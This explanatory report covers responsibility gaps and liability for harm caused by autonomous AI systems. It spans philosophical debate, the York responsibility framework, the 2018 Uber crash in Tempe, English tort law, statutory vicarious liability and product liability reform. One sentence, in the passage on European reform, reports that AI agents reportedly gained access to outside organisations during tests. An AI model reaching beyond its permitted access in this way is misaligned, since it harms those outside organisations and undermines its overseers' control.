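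Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replied that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. Holding people responsible is useful, so being unable to do so is bad. Champagne also objected that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does, but by autonomy Champagne means something close to free will, and grants that no robot has it yet. Makers of today's self-driving cars cannot predict every mistake the cars will make, but they can estimate how often mistakes will happen and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

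Porter's cases better answer the question of when gaps occur, because the care-home developers took considerable trouble and still did not foresee the injury. A more practical reply is that it is often unclear what counts as careless. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, note that engineers have no settled consensus on good practice for such systems, despite a catalogue of more than 400 standards. "Mind the Gaps" already accepts much of what Königs says, because it does not excuse negligent ignorance. The remaining dispute is about how many harms occur without negligence.

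Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates any gap. Tigard argues that holding people and things responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. Champagne finds this kind of outright denial more consistent than Königs's position. But people rarely change their moral practices without a reason, as Champagne also observes, and a need to adapt suggests that something was missing.

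The dispute has continued. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, also denies that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older one about how much reactions such as resentment and gratitude matter. If they are right, learning more about machines will not settle the dispute.

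### From one gap to many kinds of responsibility

The York researchers turned to a more practical question: who is responsible for what, and in which sense? Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they distinguish four senses of "responsible":

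- Causal responsibility means being one of the causes of an outcome, not necessarily the main one.
- Role responsibility means having the tasks or duties that go with a role. These should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the actor's other duties.
- Legal liability means being open to punishment or having to pay compensation.
- Moral responsibility requires that the actor caused the outcome voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

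AI systems can be causes and have tasks, but in this scheme they cannot have duties, legal liability or moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues argue that this is because an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does.

Their example is a fictional cargo ship with no crew. A remote operator sees a collision coming but loses the connection before acting. The ship switches to autonomous operation, fails to classify the other vessel through salt-covered cameras, and hits it. The operator had a duty to steer the ship away but could not, so that failure is not morally attributable to them. The operator may still be responsible for not raising the alarm in some other way. The owner could have foreseen that badly maintained cameras would make a collision more likely.

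The method helps to identify a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a nearby human who takes the blame for a wider failure. It is less successful as a reply to people who believe there is a responsibility gap. Porter and colleagues write that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it can "simply evaporate", but philosophers are disputing whether it can.

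In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) turned the scheme into a form of safety analysis. Engineers draw a diagram of who does what, then test each task with prompts such as "missing", "late" and "overloaded", much as they would check a chemical plant for faults. The researchers tried it on software that predicts complications in patients with type 2 diabetes. Many of the safeguards against wrong predictions depended on the doctor, who might face more work and more risk than before.

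The later study of safety evidence examined the same software's training data. Records from patients in less deprived areas outnumbered those from more deprived areas by 20 to 1. About 15% of values were missing from the more deprived patients' records, compared with about 5% for the less deprived patients. Clinic staff had kept these records to treat patients, and nobody had the job of collecting suitable data for training an AI system. This left a gap in role responsibility, which engineers can fill before anyone is hurt. Ryan and colleagues gave the developer the new task of compensating for the bias.

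### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car's software kept changing its classification of her and lost the record of her path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. The safety driver was distracted, and the software's warning came too late. Uber had deactivated an automated braking system and did little to check that its drivers were paying attention.

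The table applies the York distinctions to the crash, using the findings that Ryan and colleagues took mainly from the official accident report.

| Actor | Part in causing the crash | Moral responsibility | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Late warning | None, as it is not a moral agent | None, as it is not a legal person |
| Safety driver | Not watching the road, braking late | Answerable | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
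| Uber's self-driving unit | Poor risk analysis, driver monitoring and safety culture | Answerable as an institution | No criminal charge; settled the civil claim |
| Elaine Herzberg | Crossing illegally | Would have been answerable had she survived | None |

Tempe is a poor example of a responsibility gap because there was plenty of carelessness, so Königs could say that there were people to blame. The problem was that the consequences fell mostly on the safety driver, the person nearest the accident. The driver was the only one to face criminal punishment, although several of the failures were Uber's.

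The York researchers changed their assessment of Uber. In *What's my role?*, Ryan and colleagues treated the company's poor risk analysis as a cause of the crash, but possibly not a voluntary one, because staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising concerns. This may excuse individual employees, but it is a weak excuse for the company that discouraged them. The later study holds the company answerable, though individuals could still cite the pressure in their defence.

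It also replaces blame with answerability throughout. People are answerable if others can reasonably ask them to justify what they did, whether or not they deserve blame. Ryan and colleagues prefer answerability because engineers report mistakes more readily when they do not fear blame. It also suits cases like the care home, where people may owe an explanation for a decision that was right.

Ryan and colleagues propose including the diagrams in safety cases, as evidence that developers looked for missing or overloaded roles and dealt with them. This builds on the 2020 proposal that a safety case should show where responsibility passes from one party to another. Ryan and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real safety case. The Tempe diagram does not show that the method would have revealed the problems in advance, because the people who drew it already knew what had gone wrong.

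They also leave out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, except to note that developers may use them to write code or review safety data. In the York scheme, a language model that wrote faulty code for a car would be one of the causes of a resulting crash, but the engineers and their company would have the duty to check the code.

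## Compensation for victims, from the 2020 proposal to the liability rules of 2026

A person injured in an accident may need money for care and lost earnings, whether or not anyone deserves blame. In England, that money usually comes through tort law, which lets people sue those who have wronged them. A regulator's approval of a machine does not prevent such a claim. Burton and colleagues use English law as their example but expect the same problem in other common-law countries, such as the United States, Singapore and Australia.

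### The same accident with and without an employee

Suppose an employee, A, carelessly injures a stranger, B, while working for a company, C. B can sue A for negligence, and must show that A owed B a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. If A was driving, nobody is likely to dispute the duty, as Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan explain in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (2019).

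B can also sue C through vicarious liability if A and C have a qualifying relationship, such as employment, and A's negligence is closely connected with it. B does not have to show that C did anything wrong. This helps B because a company is more likely than its employee to have money or insurance.

Suppose C replaces A with a machine, which injures B in the same way. The machine is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort. Vicarious liability requires a tort by someone else, so B cannot hold C vicariously liable either. B can still sue C for C's own negligence, for example in choosing an unsuitable machine or neglecting its maintenance. But Burton and colleagues think a company that followed the maker's guidance will rarely be at fault, since it cannot see how the machine reaches its decisions.

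A panel of English legal experts has since confirmed the main step in this argument. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued its final legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, though an employer can be for an employee who misuses one. The statement is not law, but according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted earlier Taskforce statements.

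The Taskforce also identified an exception that "Mind the Gaps" does not discuss. Some organisations owe "non-delegable" duties, which they cannot shed by giving the work to someone else. For example, employers must provide a safe system of work, and hospitals must treat their patients safely. The Taskforce thinks that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm the organisation had to prevent, even if using the AI was not negligent. This narrows the gap for hospital patients, including those in the paper's sepsis example. A company running a delivery robot would usually owe no non-delegable duty to a pedestrian whom the robot knocks down.

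### Claims against the maker

B may have a claim against the machine's maker under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes liability for defective products without proof of fault. B must still prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. That is difficult if the product met the regulator's standards. People are also entitled to expect less safety when everyone knows about the danger, as with hot coffee, and Burton and colleagues think the same will apply to autonomous systems.

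The Act probably covers software only when the maker supplies it in a physical medium, so it is unclear whether cloud services and updates sent over the internet are covered. The maker has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product. So if a robot learned a dangerous habit in service, B would have to show that the way it learned was already defective when the maker supplied it. The maker also has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect, though courts have applied this defence narrowly.

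B can sue the maker for negligence without relying on the legal definition of a product, but must then prove fault. B might have to show that the maker tested the design inadequately and should have foreseen the risk. A maker may still take a known risk if there is genuine demand for the product, the maker has made it as safe as it can at reasonable cost, and the danger is not far out of proportion to the benefits. Burton and colleagues therefore expect negligence law to allow incomplete specifications.

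### Statutory vicarious liability and tech neutrality

"Mind the Gaps" proposes a statute that would treat the machine as if it were a person, but only to make its user, or "principal", liable for what it does. It points out that autonomous systems can already form contracts on behalf of a principal, so treating them as a kind of agent in tort would not be outlandish.

They justify this by a principle they call tech neutrality. Tort law should favour new technology that is safer for third parties than what it replaces, discourage technology that is more dangerous, and do neither when the risk is the same. The present law violates this principle because a company can reduce its liability by replacing employees with machines, even if the machines hurt more people.

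In an invented example, a delivery company is choosing between human couriers and two kinds of robot. The company compensates victims of careless couriers for all their losses, but victims of the robots for only a tenth of theirs.

| Yearly cost | Human couriers | Riskier robots | Safer robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the service | £100,000 | £95,000 | £95,000 |
| Harm from acts that would be negligent in a person | £10,000 | £20,000 | £5,000 |
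| Company's total under present law | £110,000 | £97,000 | £95,500 |
| Company's total under statutory vicarious liability | £110,000 | £115,000 | £100,000 |

Under present law, the riskier robots cost the company £13,000 a year less than couriers, although they do twice as much harm. The safer robots save it only another £1,500. Under statutory vicarious liability, the riskier robots become the most expensive option and the safer ones remain the cheapest.

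Too much liability would also distort the choice between couriers and robots. Suppose each causes another £12,000 of harm in accidents that involve no carelessness. Victims of a careful courier cannot recover that money. If the law made the company pay it only for robots, the safer robots would cost £112,000, and the company would keep its couriers. Burton and colleagues warn against letting victims claim for harm by a machine when they could not claim for the same harm by a person.

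"Mind the Gaps" also rejects relying only on stronger claims against makers, because users would still not pay for the harm. This argument is only partly convincing. A maker that had to pay £20,000 a year for harm would probably raise its price, so the company using its robots would pay indirectly. But the maker might charge every customer the same, including one that ran its robots at school closing time or never cleaned their cameras. Making users pay directly gives each of them a stronger reason to take care.

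Phillip Morgan, the lawyer among the six, still supports the proposal. In *Tort Law and AI*, Lim and Morgan (2024) call the principle "tech-impartial" and would limit statutory vicarious liability to commercial settings. That limit fits an argument about replacing employees, but it leaves a smaller liability gap in the home. The owner of a robot mower that injures a neighbour may not be liable, even though someone who carelessly caused the same injury while mowing the lawn would be.

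### When is a machine negligent?

The remedy needs a standard for judging what the machine did. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc points out that current law can hold people and companies, but not products, to standards of behaviour. Burton and colleagues suggest asking whether the act would be a tort if a person had done it, but they do not develop the test.

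It would work well for many accidents, including some caused by errors that no human would make. A person who drove into a clearly visible pedestrian would normally be negligent, so a court could easily judge the car's driving without finding out why its network had mistaken the pedestrian for a road sign.

The test is less suitable when a machine has abilities that people lack. A car that could have stopped in time but didn't would still meet a human standard if no human driver could have stopped. According to the student law review RSRR, Ryan Abbott would compare machines with human workers until the machines outperform them, and then with similar technology on the market. A court would have to decide when machines had reached that point. The change would also reduce tech neutrality, since a company could then be liable for a machine that drove better than any employee.

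A driverless fleet can cause harm that no single human driver could. For example, a network failure could stop 300 driverless taxis at once, blocking a whole district so that an ambulance cannot get through. Stopping might be reasonable for each taxi. Any fault would lie in how somebody designed or ran the fleet, which ordinary negligence law addresses better than a comparison with a human driver.

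In medicine, the human standard may leave many patients without compensation. English law does not treat doctors as negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. Because doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, software could give advice that harms a patient and still pass this test. This result is tech-neutral, because the patient would have had no claim against a human doctor who gave the same advice.

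### User or maker?

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, have developed a rival proposal for American roads. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) argue for a statute that creates a legal fiction, the "computer driver". As they explain in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a court could find the computer driver negligent if it took less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. The maker would then pay compensation.

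The proposal spares victims the expense of finding a defect in the software. Product liability would keep its usual role but no longer be the only remedy for everyday crashes, according to Safe Autonomy's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023). Koopman and Widen treat avoiding negligent driving as a requirement for acceptable safety, in addition to reducing overall risk. Even if a maker's fleet caused half as many deaths as human drivers, the maker would still owe compensation to a pedestrian hit by one of its cars that ran a red light.

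In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman address cars that pass control back to a person. They distinguish testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes, and set out rules for when responsibility moves from the computer to the human. Without such rules, a manufacturer might escape liability by blaming whoever was in the driver's seat.

If one company builds and runs a fleet of taxis, it pays under either proposal. The passenger uses the taxi but controls little beyond the destination, and so would make a poor "principal". The proposals differ when the user and maker are different companies. The traditional tests in English law are who controls the worker and whose organisation the work belongs to. A hospital decides when to consult a cloud-based sepsis tool, but the developer determines how it works and can change it overnight. "Mind the Gaps" gives no rule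 for choosing between them.

Making the user pay is also politically difficult. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. Statutory vicarious liability could worsen this unless users could recover the compensation from developers, and a developer's standard contract might rule that out. A better version would let the victim sue the user and protect the user's right to claim from the developer.

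Other lawyers doubt that the law needs a new kind of liability. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that AI systems do not inflict harm "as such" and that the main difficulty is tracing it to the conduct of many people. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, prefers targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would be a substantial change in American law, because makers are generally liable for manufacturing defects even if they were careful.

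The Taskforce likewise thinks that existing English law can handle most cases. If several parties each broke a duty of care, a victim may need to show only that one of them materially contributed to the harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce also thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems do without human input. But these routes mostly require someone to have been at fault, so they do not replace B's lost claim against an employer who did nothing wrong.

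### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Parliament had already legislated for one kind of autonomous system in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. Burton and colleagues call this an ad hoc solution. It relies on insurance being compulsory, which is true in very few areas of English law, and it doesn't cover people injured by other autonomous systems.

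As worded, the Act also goes beyond technological neutrality. A pedestrian injured by a careful human driver may get nothing, while one injured by an automated car does not have to show that the car drove badly. Parliament gave victims of automated cars better protection at the risk of making those cars more expensive to insure.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this route to compensation and adds a system for authorising vehicles. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is close to Koopman and Widen's, but it governs authorisation, not compensation. In 2025 the government set a target of putting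 the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

### Reforming product liability

For other machines, most reform has concerned manufacturers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began consulting on changes to the 1987 Act. The table compares the directive with the Law Commission's provisional proposals in *Product liability*.

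| Obstacle for the victim | EU directive | Law Commission's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Software may not be a product | Covers software, however supplied | Would cover software and AI, however supplied |
| Defect arose after supply | Maker can be liable for software and updates under its control | Would clarify liability after substantial modification and update the defences for digital products |
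| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Keeps the defence, but countries may restrict it | Would keep the defence |
| Defect is hard to prove | Court can presume a defect in some cases | Would allow a presumption in exceptionally difficult cases |

These changes address several weaknesses that Burton and colleagues found in claims against manufacturers. The presumptions may matter most, since a victim rarely has access to the software or its records. But the victim's claim still depends on a defect, and an employer who replaces staff with machines still escapes vicarious liability.

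The Law Commission's consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Meanwhile, CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU directive by 9 December 2026, so a victim in Belfast could have a better claim than a victim of the same faulty software in London.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and link a defendant's fault to the harm. Because it still required fault, it would not have restored B's claim against a blameless employer.

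Several members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gained access to outside organisations during tests. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. Product liability may not cover harm caused by a system during testing if its developer has not yet put it on the market.

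In its 2025 discussion paper on AI, the Law Commission warned of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm and asked whether to consider a more radical idea, legal personality for AI, as PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it. Legal personality alone would be of little use to B, because a machine with no money or insurance could not pay damages.

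It is difficult to tell whether "Mind the Gaps" influenced any of this. The 2018 Act predates it, and statutes and directives do not cite academic articles. The Law Commission's "liability gaps" resemble the paper's, but the phrase is too common to prove a connection. The University of York's page on Dr Phillip Morgan lists the Commission among the bodies that have cited Morgan's work, but does not specify which work.

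### Doctors as "liability sinks"

"Mind the Gaps" raised the concern that nobody might have to compensate people harmed by an advisory system. If a doctor reasonably relies on the system's bad advice, the doctor is not negligent, and the patient may have no claim, even though a human adviser who gave the same advice would have been negligent.

Tom Lawton and colleagues, including Morgan, Porter and Habli, raised the opposite concern in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). When a doctor approves a software recommendation, they may serve as little more than a check on the machine yet remain legally liable for a decision based on advice they could neither fully understand nor control. Lawton and colleagues also warn that this could distress doctors after a patient is harmed, and they favour designs that leave doctors free to weigh treatments against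 a patient's wishes.

Both problems can arise, because the outcome depends on what a court considers reasonable reliance on the software. If the court expects doctors to catch the software's mistakes, the patient is compensated and the doctor is blamed. If it accepts that the doctor could not have caught the mistake, the doctor is cleared and the patient may go uncompensated, unless the hospital's non-delegable duty applies. An NHS hospital would normally pay the damages for a negligent employee, so its doctors are likely to suffer more professionally and personally than financially.

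Refusing to use AI may not protect doctors either. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce warned that professionals could be liable for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

### Soft law

Burton and colleagues knew that legislation would be slow, so they also proposed "soft law", such as an industry-wide code of practice that could include compensation for people harmed by autonomous systems. Auditors might qualify the annual reports of companies that broke the code, and courts might use it to decide what care to expect of the industry. The code could also have influence in more than one country.

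The part about courts has proved the most realistic. Professional bodies such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors have published guidance on using AI, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects it to influence how courts assess liability. Such guidance helps victims show that a professional was careless, but it does not get them compensation when nobody was careless. The companies most likely to cause harm also have the least reason to join a voluntary compensation scheme.

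In the related field of cybersecurity, the British government is reconsidering its reliance on voluntary codes. In its October 2026 budget, it promised to consult on who should be liable for breaches caused by insecure technology, as Martin reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (2026).

Burton and colleagues also wanted regulators to weigh benefits explicitly against risks, and to give people a way to contest a system's decisions, which they thought might be more practical than explaining those decisions. They welcomed government support for schemes that let regulators experiment with new rules. Six years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that there was still no single body coordinating the regulation of AI in the UK, and that people harmed by AI could be left without redress.
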